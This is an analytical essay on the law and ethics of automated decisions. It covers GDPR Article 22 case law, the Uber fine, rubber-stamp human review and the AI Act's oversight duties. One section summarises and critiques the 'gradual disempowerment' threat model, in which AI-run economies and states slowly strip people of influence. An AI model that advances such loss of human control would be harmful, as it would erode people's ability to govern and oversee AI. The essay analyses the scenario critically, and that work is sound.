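So a reviewer who looks useless to her own employer may still be valuable to applicants. But this depends heavily on the reviewers making different mistakes. If they all find the same wrong rejections convincing, the applicant is no better off.

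Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for reliance on a shared system. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that it can harm the employers too. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool, and each can rank candidates itself or use a common algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. Each firm can do best by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet together they may hire worse people than if both had kept their own methods. This is because a second firm that does its own ranking independently assesses the candidates the first firm left behind, while one that uses the shared algorithm takes the next name on the same list.

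Real employers set different cut-offs, want different skills and see different applicants, which reduces the overlap between their decisions. But they also made the same mistakes as one another long before they had software, for example by turning down people with foreign names. Today's overlap should therefore be compared with the overlap that people would produce without software, which could be large.

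Institutions that use different products can still make the same errors. In 2023 Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues examined commercial systems that classify text, images and speech, and found that some users were misclassified by every available system. When one system improved, the improvement mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues reported that when two language models both answered a question wrong in one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

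A shared model could still be better for applicants overall. If it wrongly rejected only 5% of good applicants, the average number of wrongful rejections per good applicant would fall from two to 0.5, and the developer could fix an error for all ten employers at once. But all ten employers would still reject that 5%, who would have trouble finding out why, since each employer would see only its own decision.

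### Losing influence without a takeover

The applicant whom everyone rejects at least lives in an economy that needs workers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider what would happen if it no longer did. They argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power, in six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
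2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those outcomes more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence over one makes it harder to keep influence over the rest.
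6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or shape what happens, and might not even be able to meet their basic needs.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Shops sell coffee because customers want it and have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, wages would largely disappear, and businesses would have less reason to serve people who lived on them. This could happen without any company intending it. A firm might replace its accounts department with software to save money, then let software choose its suppliers because it chose better. Competitors that kept people in charge would lose business. Young people would see little point in training as accountants, which would make the firm's choice harder to reverse.

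States depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and everyday cooperation. A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and could use AI to influence what they believed. In culture, ideologies that destroyed their followers have usually died out with them, but that limit would disappear if AI systems could spread such ideologies without human followers.

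Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than today, through shares or a basic income, but have little say in the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and some would struggle to afford necessities. Making each AI system obey its owner would not prevent either outcome, because the owners would still face the same competition.

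If states look after people mainly because they need them, people would be in danger once that need was gone. But democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work. One could reply that pensioners vote, and that their votes count because the state can't easily defy a population whose work and taxes it needs. The evidence from oil-rich countries is mixed. Several that need little tax from their citizens have remained autocratic, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. However, Norway still needs its citizens to work, so its example doesn't show what would happen to a democracy that didn't.

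The third step is also open to doubt. After earlier automation, people moved to more complicated work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI could eventually do that work too. Even then, people who owned the companies would keep some influence without working for them. That influence might exist in name only if the companies' systems acted too quickly and on too large a scale for the owners to follow.

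In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios in which society slides gradually towards catastrophe include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the slide, so people in them offer no meaningful opposition. People react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. A rumour that a bank is failing can bring it down, and a widespread belief that AI will take away people's livelihoods could similarly cause strikes, bans or a change of government long before that happened. Jedlička expects conflict, reversals and different paths in different countries, and thinks the greatest disruption may come from anticipation of advanced AI.

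Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies that profit from AI to spend money to influence politics and public opinion, which would weaken attempts to protect human jobs by law. Jedlička's objection is a reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth and unnoticed, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Robodebt is evidence for both sides. Critics, tribunals and courts eventually ended it, and an inquiry exposed how it had happened. But ending it took more than four years in a democracy with a free press, even though anyone could check the sum with a calculator.

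There is no direct evidence yet that losses of influence in different parts of society reinforce one another as the fifth step requires. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment if it does happen.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

Kulveit and colleagues expect much of the pressure to come from companies, so it matters whether companies see a problem. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) checked which of the 24 AI risks from their expert survey large companies had publicly acknowledged. They collected 539 annual reports and other documents for the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900.

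Only four of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the risk of losing human agency, while six acknowledged overreliance and 41 acknowledged discrimination. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 0.4% acknowledged loss of agency, but the true share could be as high as about 3%. The estimate rests on the same four companies, because none of the 100 sampled from the lower ranks mentioned the risk.

All four were in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications. None of the 21 banks, insurers and other financial firms in the top 100 acknowledged the risk to human agency, although experts consider finance one of the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks in general. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk at all.

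A company that doesn't mention protecting human agency may still be doing it. A bank, for example, might have a well-trained clerk check every refusal but never describe the check in those terms. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, but they rarely linked it to a particular risk, so Saeri and colleagues could not tell what most of the measures were for. A company may also acknowledge a risk without acting on it, for example if its legal department added the sentence. The sample also omits OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed when the researchers drew it up.

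Saeri and colleagues want large companies to report on a common set of AI risks, with additions for their sector and their role in developing or using AI. They cite climate reporting as an encouraging example. After Britain required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. Loss of agency would be harder to report than emissions, which are measured in tonnes, because there is no agreed way to measure how much of a lending decision a bank's staff still make.

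## The right to a human decision

A woman whose bank has just refused her a loan needs a right she can invoke herself, whatever the bank reports about its AI risks. The GDPR has given her one since May 2018. Article 22 bans some decisions in which no person takes part. Where it permits such decisions, it usually lets her demand that a human intervene.

### Article 22, element by element

Article 22 gives a person the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The word "right" is slightly misleading, because she doesn't have to claim it. In their 2017 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities read the article as a prohibition, and the EU Court of Justice agreed in 2023. A bank that makes a forbidden decision therefore breaks the law even if nobody complains.

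Many disputes are about the word "solely". The article generally doesn't apply if a clerk really assesses the file and could decide otherwise, even if she looks at the score first.

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights, for instance by ending a contract or denying a benefit. "Similarly significant" is vaguer. Under the 2017 guidelines, it depends on whether a decision could seriously affect someone's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it could exclude people or discriminate against them. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention. Most targeted advertising doesn't have a similarly significant effect, but the guidelines suggest that repeatedly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to someone in financial trouble could.

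An organisation may still take a solely automated decision of this kind in three situations:

1. The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
2. EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, as with some checks for tax fraud.
3. The person has explicitly consented.

A bank will usually rely on the contract exception or on consent. Under the guidelines' strict reading of "necessary", the contract exception fails if a less intrusive method would work as well. But the guidelines also say that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may have no practical alternative to automatic shortlisting, and a large online lender could argue the same. Someone who needs €10,000 will readily consent, but her consent may be invalid if she had no real choice.

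A bank that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If the bank relies on a law, that law must provide the safeguards. So for most loan applicants, the "right to a human decision" is a right to have a human review the machine's decision afterwards. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin.

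### Who decides when a lender buys the score?

Many lenders buy credit scores, and in Germany they often buy them from an agency called SCHUFA. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA gave it a poor assessment of her. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached that assessment. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because it only supplied information to lenders.

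If SCHUFA was right that it had made no decision, OQ could not get a useful explanation, because the lender that had made the decision didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court of Justice rejected this argument on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

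The judgment widened Article 22 considerably. A probability can now count as a decision, and the article can apply even when a clerk makes the final decision. SCHUFA itself also needs an exception, which is awkward because loan applicants usually have no contract with it. The Court doubted that the German provision on credit scores was a sufficient legal basis, but left that question to the German court.

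The Court set no threshold for "strongly". Lenders who refuse 97 of every 100 applicants with a poor score clearly draw strongly on it. If they refuse 60, we would need to know how many of those they would have refused without the score. The case also involved two separate organisations. The Court's reasoning seems to apply just as well when a bank's own data team calculates the score and passes it to a clerk, but the Court didn't have to decide that.

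### What an explanation has to contain

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check.

The Court held that the credit agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to reach the result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. The agency didn't have to describe every step of the calculation, and might satisfy the requirement by telling her how much different data would have changed the result.

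The surgeon who has just moved to town could learn in this way that the model put her risk of default at 8%, above the bank's cut-off of 5%, and that two years in her current job would have lowered it to 4%. She could then object that she had changed hospitals, not careers. But explanations of this kind can also mislead, because the bank chooses which facts to mention. Owning a home, for example, might also have brought her risk below the cut-off. She also wouldn't learn whether it is reasonable to hold a new job against anyone.

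A company that wants to keep trade secrets out of the explanation must show the disputed information to a data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right of access. National law may not deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation that isn't limited to decisions made "solely" by automated means, so a bank can't avoid explaining a decision by involving an employee. The right covers seriously harmful decisions that a deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those for credit scoring and recruitment. The person affected may ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

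But Article 86 gives her no right to have anyone reconsider the decision. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation, and only to AI systems, so it would probably not have covered Robodebt.

### The fine on Uber

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers' accounts if it detected signs of fraud or if their passenger ratings were too low. Drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. A driver with a blocked account earns nothing through Uber, so these decisions easily count as significant.

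In France, 171 Uber drivers complained to the data protection authority, CNIL, through a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, and in August 2026 it fined the company €824,990,000. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the EDPB, the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, lists two violations. Uber had made fully automated decisions that Article 22 prohibits, and it had told drivers less about them than Article 13 requires.

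Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports that the fine is the second-largest ever under the GDPR, after Meta's €1.2 billion fine. Some of the French drivers were suspected of taking unnecessary detours to raise their fares. Gore-Langton dates the events to 2020–2022, a shorter period than the official summary gives.

Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it strongly disagreed with the decision. It told reporters that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions, and that it no longer closes accounts permanently through automated systems alone. This defence is mostly about current practice. The Dutch authority agrees that the violations have stopped, but the fine is for earlier years. Uber's assurance about automated systems covers only permanent closures, so it is unclear how much a person contributes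 before a temporary suspension, which can still cost a driver a week's income.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. It is also appealing a 2024 fine of €290 million, which grew out of the same complaints and concerned transfers of drivers' data to the United States. Even if the new fine stands, the money will go to the Dutch state. Drivers who want compensation for lost earnings have to claim it separately, at least four years after the events.

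### Rules in Britain and the United States

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and replaced it in February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D of its own version of the GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The main change is that organisations no longer need a contract, consent or a special law to take such decisions. The old restrictions remain only for decisions that use sensitive data. Another provision rules out one legal basis for processing.

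A British loan applicant keeps most of her protection. The bank must tell her about the decision, let her make her case, provide human intervention if she wants it and allow her to contest the result. The change matters more for people who haven't applied for or agreed to anything, such as someone a fraud-detection service puts on a list. The British government can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, a power it could use to prevent rubber-stamping or to allow it.

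SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog post that draws on law firms' analyses of the bill, describes California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers may not discipline or dismiss anyone solely on the basis of an automated system. If they rely primarily on one for such a decision, a human reviewer must first corroborate its output with other information, such as work samples, managers' evaluations or interviews with witnesses. Employers may not use an output that the reviewer can't corroborate or considers inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

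The worker then receives a written notice and can ask for a description of the data used. But workers can't sue under the act, and penalties are at most $500 per violation. If each of Uber's 171 French complainants counted as one violation, the penalties would total at most $85,500. An earlier bill would also have required employers to tell workers about these systems in advance. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he thought its notification requirements would burden businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools".

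American lenders have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to notify applicants within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and to give specific reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that an applicant failed to reach the required score isn't specific enough. The rule applies whether a clerk or software made the decision, so there is no need to establish that it was "solely" automated, but it doesn't entitle applicants to have a human reconsider.

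| Rule | What triggers it | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with serious effects | A ban with three exceptions, usually with human intervention and a chance to contest |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A seriously harmful decision based on a listed high-risk AI system | An explanation |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | A serious decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest |
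| California, SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal based primarily on an automated system | Human corroboration beforehand and a notice afterwards |
| US Regulation B | Any refusal of credit | Specific reasons |

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new wording would have let an organisation take solely automated decisions if one of the three exceptions applied, and rely on the contract exception even where a person could have taken the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this turned a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions.

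"Forbidden unless" and "allowed only if" are logically equivalent, but replacing the first with the second could still influence how courts treat doubtful cases, and the individual would no longer hold an explicit right. The change to "necessary" would probably matter more. At present, a bank has to consider whether a less intrusive method would do, which could mean having a clerk make the decision.

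The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, rejected the new structure early on. EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and explains the looser meaning of "necessary" in recital 38, part of the law's preamble. The Council's May draft kept the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision. Under its version of the recital, a company that can choose between equally effective automated methods should pick the less intrusive one. This would largely remove the comparison with a human decision-maker, even though the prohibition would stay.

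On 21 October 2026 the governments' ambassadors agreed on the Council's negotiating position. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes agreed changes on AI training, cookies and security incident reporting but none on automated decisions, so the spring compromise probably survived.

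The European Parliament has not yet settled its position. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, counts more than 1,000 amendments there. Rudl expects the Parliament to settle it in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. The present Article 22 remains in force until the two institutions agree on a final text.

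### Why should a human decide?

All these laws assume that human involvement is worth something, but they don't spell out why. The case for a right to a human decision can be put together like this:

1. A serious decision should respect a person's dignity by treating her as someone who can answer back.
2. She deserves reasons that apply to her own case, from someone who will reconsider if she shows that they are wrong.
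3. Every general rule has cruel or absurd results in some cases that nobody foresaw, so someone must be able to show mercy and make an exception.
4. Someone must be accountable for the decision.
5. A machine that decides alone can't meet these requirements.
6. Therefore a person should take serious decisions, or at least be able to change them.

The premise about dignity is plausible only for some decisions. Few drivers feel degraded when a camera catches them speeding, and a contemptuous official can be far more insulting than an automated letter. The premise seems stronger when a decision judges someone's honesty, as when Uber's software flagged drivers as possible fraudsters, because being unable to answer an accusation is usually more humiliating than getting the wrong credit limit.

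An organisation can often explain an automated decision quite well, as the Austrian case suggests. Its explanation may even be more reliable than a clerk's explanation of her own decision. Pilots in one simulator study remembered warning signs that had never appeared, and a clerk may similarly give reasons that had little to do with her decision. Humans used to have a clearer advantage in reconsidering decisions. But current AI agents can read a complaint, ask for missing documents and change a result, so the fifth premise is weaker than it was when the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016.

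The best reason to involve a human is mercy, which depends on someone noticing that a case is unusual. An experienced clerk would see at once that the surgeon's short employment record means something different from that of a man who keeps losing jobs. However, a clerk who is free to make exceptions may make them mostly for people who remind her of herself. She also needs the legal power to make them. Plenty of human officials were involved in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, but until 2019 the courts held that the law required parents to repay everything.

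Accountability doesn't require a human in each case. The Dutch authority fined Uber as a company without needing to find an individual reviewer to blame. Adding a human may even misplace the blame. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) describes border police who search passengers picked out by an algorithm. The officers can hardly ignore the recommendation, yet they are personally liable for mistakes. No comparable rule covers the software's developers. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

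### Huq's alternative

*A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by the American law professor Aziz Huq, examines several justifications for such a right, including accuracy, participation and the giving of reasons. Huq concludes that none supports a general right to a human decision, and that people would often be better off with a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision".

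Suppose clerks wrongly refuse 12 of every 100 good loan applicants and a machine wrongly refuses six. A good applicant who insists on a clerk doubles her chance of being wrongly refused. A law that guarantees her a clerk might protect her dignity, but it would make her less likely to get the loan. Research on statistical prediction since Meehl suggests that this can happen in practice.

In statistics, a model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the events occur. Of the applicants it gives an 8% risk of default, about 8% should default. This is a weak requirement on its own. If 10% of all borrowers default, a model that gives everyone a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which borrowers are more likely to default. Huq's proposal is also meant to deal with discrimination, privacy and due process, so courts would have to demand much more than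 calibration in this narrow sense.

Even a much better model would offer little to the surgeon. Calibration is measured across groups, so a model can be well calibrated for people with her profile and still be wrong about her. If her only right is to a well-calibrated machine, she has no grounds for complaint. Huq could answer that a clerk would misjudge other people instead, and more of them. That is a good argument for using the model to make first decisions, but it doesn't show that she should have no recourse afterwards.

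The two rights can be combined by having a tested machine decide first and a human hear appeals. Limiting human review to appeals can also make it correct more errors than it adds. Suppose a machine refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and a clerk overturns 20% of the wrong refusals she reviews and 5% of the right ones. If she reviews all 1,000, she corrects 20 errors and makes 45 new ones. If she reviews only contested refusals, and half of the 100 wrongly refused applicants contest but only 100 of the other 900 do, she corrects ten errors and makes five.

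The same mediocre clerk is now useful because the applicants have done some of the sorting by deciding whether to contest. In this example, she improves the overall result as long as wrongly refused people are more than 2.25 times as likely to contest as the others. They may not be, since someone with a bad score often can't tell whether it is wrong, which is one reason explanations matter. People who have little time, speak the language poorly or distrust institutions may also not contest, and a right that depends on complaints won't help them.

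Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson replied differently in 2019, arguing that those who judge others should be people who could themselves be judged, and that a machine fails this condition however accurate it is. Their argument is quite persuasive for a jury that may send someone to prison, but most applicants for a €10,000 loan would presumably prefer the more accurate decision.

### The clerk who signs everything

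A company can try to escape Article 22 by adding a person who approves whatever the machine decides. Wagner calls this "quasi-automation". This takes little staff time. A bank with 100,000 applications a year would need 5,000 hours to check each file for three minutes, but only about 280 hours if a clerk spent ten seconds on each.

The applicant may be worse off with a clerk who only signs the bank's automated decision than with no clerk at all. If the signature makes the decision count as human, the applicant loses the rights to human intervention, to contest the decision and to information about the logic behind it.

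Wagner gives several examples of people who have a formal role but little real say. An EU border guard has an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Facebook's content moderators have had a few seconds for each post. Drivers of partly automated cars need around ten seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds for adequate control, which is too long for most emergencies. In each case, the human's presence reassures the public and provides someone to blame.

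It is hard to tell from outside whether a human decided to dismiss an Amazon warehouse worker. In 2018 a lawyer for the company wrote that its system automatically generated warnings and dismissals over productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon later denied that an automatic system dismissed people, and said that supervisors could override it. According to SmarterArticles, about 300 of the roughly 2,500 full-time workers at a Baltimore site lost their jobs for inefficiency in about a year. The blog objects that, under SB 947, a reviewer could corroborate a machine's output with the machine's own numbers. The bill's list of other evidence makes this harder, but personnel files may well contain the same productivity figures.

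Regulators have tried to rule out token human review. The EU's 2017 guidelines set much the same test of meaningful involvement as the British regulator's draft. Courts have applied similar standards. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases of several drivers whose accounts it had closed over alleged fraud, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's part in the decisions was little more than symbolic.

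Wagner offers seven criteria for spotting quasi-automation:

1. The reviewer has little time for the task.
2. She lacks the qualifications for it.
3. She bears heavy legal liability if something goes wrong.
4. She gets little support, for example with distressing material.
5. She has to adapt to the system rather than the other way round.
6. She can't see all the relevant information.
7. She lacks the authority to change decisions, or almost never uses it.

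Most of these criteria are sensible and fairly easy to check. The liability criterion is doubtful on its own, because surgeons and pilots carry heavy liability and also have real authority. It makes sense only when combined with a lack of control.

The seventh criterion has a similar weakness, because an override rate means little unless we know how often the machine is wrong. A company could meet the criterion by telling its clerks to overturn one decision in 20, but this would produce many bad decisions.

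Wagner wants lawmakers to extend the rules on full automation to quasi-automation. Laws can also use a broader trigger, such as California's "primarily" or the AI Act's "on the basis of the output". Employers and banks then gain less by adding a clerk who does nothing. But a broad trigger also covers reviewers who do their job well, and it can burden organisations that use fairly simple tools, which was Newsom's complaint about the earlier California bill. Such a trigger seems reasonable for a mere duty to explain, as in Article 86, but not for a ban.

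Some rubber-stamping shows up in ordinary records. A clerk who signs 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, so if a proper check takes three minutes, she can't have properly checked them all. If she spends three minutes on each file and still signs everything, no one can tell from the records whether she agreed with the machine or had stopped looking for reasons to disagree.

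## The duty of human oversight

An applicant can use her right to a human decision only if she knows that a machine was involved and is willing to object. The duty of human oversight in the EU AI Act requires firms that build or use certain systems to put someone in a position to catch mistakes, even if nobody complains and even if a clerk formally makes every decision.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

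The duty covers "high-risk" systems. These are AI systems for uses listed in an annex to the Act, including credit scoring and recruitment, and AI that serves a safety function in products EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Article 14 mainly binds the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things the overseer must be able to do:

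1. Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to spot malfunctions and unexpected results.
2. Remain aware of automation bias.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The provider of a credit score might have to tell a bank clerk that the score is unreliable for people who have just moved, explain what the number means, and give her a way to enter a different decision. The provider can build these measures into the software or specify them for the bank to carry out. How much it has to do depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

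The second item on the list requires the provider to enable the clerk to stay aware of automation bias, but nobody has to show that she resists it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming this bias in a statute. A warning on the screen might satisfy the wording, but it probably wouldn't reduce the bias much. Skitka told students that their cockpit aid could be wrong, and on average they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

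Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the check disproportionate. A false match can do the most harm in these fields because it can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

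Article 26 binds the deployer, in this case the bank. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the bank has reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

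The bank can otherwise organise its staff as it likes. Article 26 doesn't limit how many files a clerk may handle in an hour. "Support" arguably includes enough time, but a bank that wanted to give a clerk 400 files a day could argue that it doesn't.

### Postponed until 2027 and 2028

The high-risk rules were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a separate law from the unfinished proposal on Article 22 of the GDPR. According to the preamble of the Omnibus, compliance was more burdensome than expected because the technical standards and the national arrangements for checking compliance were late. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for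 regulated products.

Some systems will remain exempt for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm note, explains that a listed system already on the market before the December 2027 date has to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. A bank could therefore install a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030.

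The duty could also shrink for some products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes a new clause on limiting Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, where product law protects people at least as well. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this covers. Another amendment weakened firms' general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Firms now only have to take measures to support that understanding, although Article 26 still requires them to give overseers the necessary training.

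### Canada's rule for federal agencies

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal agencies. Under its 2021 version, if a decision is likely to have a high or very high impact, the agency must include specific points at which a human can intervene, and "the final decision must be made by a human" (quoted in Green, 2022, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*).

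Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but not that a person make each decision, although Article 22 of the GDPR limits decisions that are "solely" automated. The Canadian rule is easier to check, because an auditor can see whose name is on the decision, but it is also easier to satisfy by rubber-stamping. Under the European rule, an auditor could still ask whether the official who signed understood the output. That is much harder to establish, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish it.

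### Four assumptions behind the duty

Both rules assume that oversight prevents enough harm to be worth having. This requires four things to be true:

1. A person is present and attentive while the system is working.
2. She notices when it makes a mistake.
3. She can do something about it.
4. She corrects enough mistakes to justify the cost.

Weaknesses in the first three multiply. Suppose a clerk pays attention to 80% of the files, notices 40% of the errors in those, and has the authority to correct 75% of the errors she notices. She then stops only 24% of all errors. Giving her full authority would raise this to 32%.

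The first assumption can fail even when someone is sitting at the controls. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was watching a television show on her phone, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data. Investigators also found that Uber had not done enough to keep her attentive. Relying on the machine to alert its operator would be risky, because it may not detect that human intervention is needed. In a fatal crash in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky.

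Most of the evidence, including the experiments on automation bias, suggests that people often miss automated systems' errors. Police in London who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they were. But Green also cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. They may have done better because they had other information about the families, while a police officer may have only two similar faces to compare.

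Even overseers who notice an error may be unable to act on it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but according to the EDPS, heavy workloads, too little training and unclear guidelines made this difficult, and some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that workplaces penalise the person the AI Act requires, someone who can override the system.

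The fourth assumption depends on which decisions people override. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, but that figure means little without knowing how many of the recommendations were wrong. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial. According to Green, this inflated detention rates, and judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The judges may sometimes have had information that the algorithms lacked, but that would hardly explain the racial difference.

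Whether human review is worthwhile also depends on its cost. Suppose a bank's clerks spend 5,000 hours a year checking 100,000 applications, the machine is wrong about 1,000 of them, and the clerks correct 24% of these errors. Each of the 240 corrections then takes about 21 hours, or roughly €830 if an hour costs €40. That may be worth paying to prevent the wrongful refusal of a mortgage, but not of a phone contract costing €10 a month. The calculation also leaves out the correct decisions that the clerks wrongly overturn, which the joint-accuracy formula would subtract.

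### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches share two flaws.

The first flaw is that people can't provide the oversight the rules require. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions change nothing where an official already signs off on the decision, as is usual in criminal justice and child welfare. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and in most of the studies Green reviews, people's overrides made decisions worse. Documents that call for meaningful oversight generally require that overseers be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and consider all the relevant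 information. But officials can usually disagree already, and explanations sometimes make people trust wrong advice more.

An algorithm can change what people pay attention to, which makes it difficult for them to consider everything. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, apparently without realising it. A judge who rejects the score's recommendation may therefore still have given risk more weight because of the score.

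Green thinks this problem is built into the task. Agencies adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions. They also want both the consistency of rules and the flexibility of human judgment, but don't say which should prevail when the two conflict.

The second flaw is that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias but allowed judges to use the scores as long as they exercised discretion and saw a list of warnings. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because the scores can improve sentencing only by changing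 some sentences.

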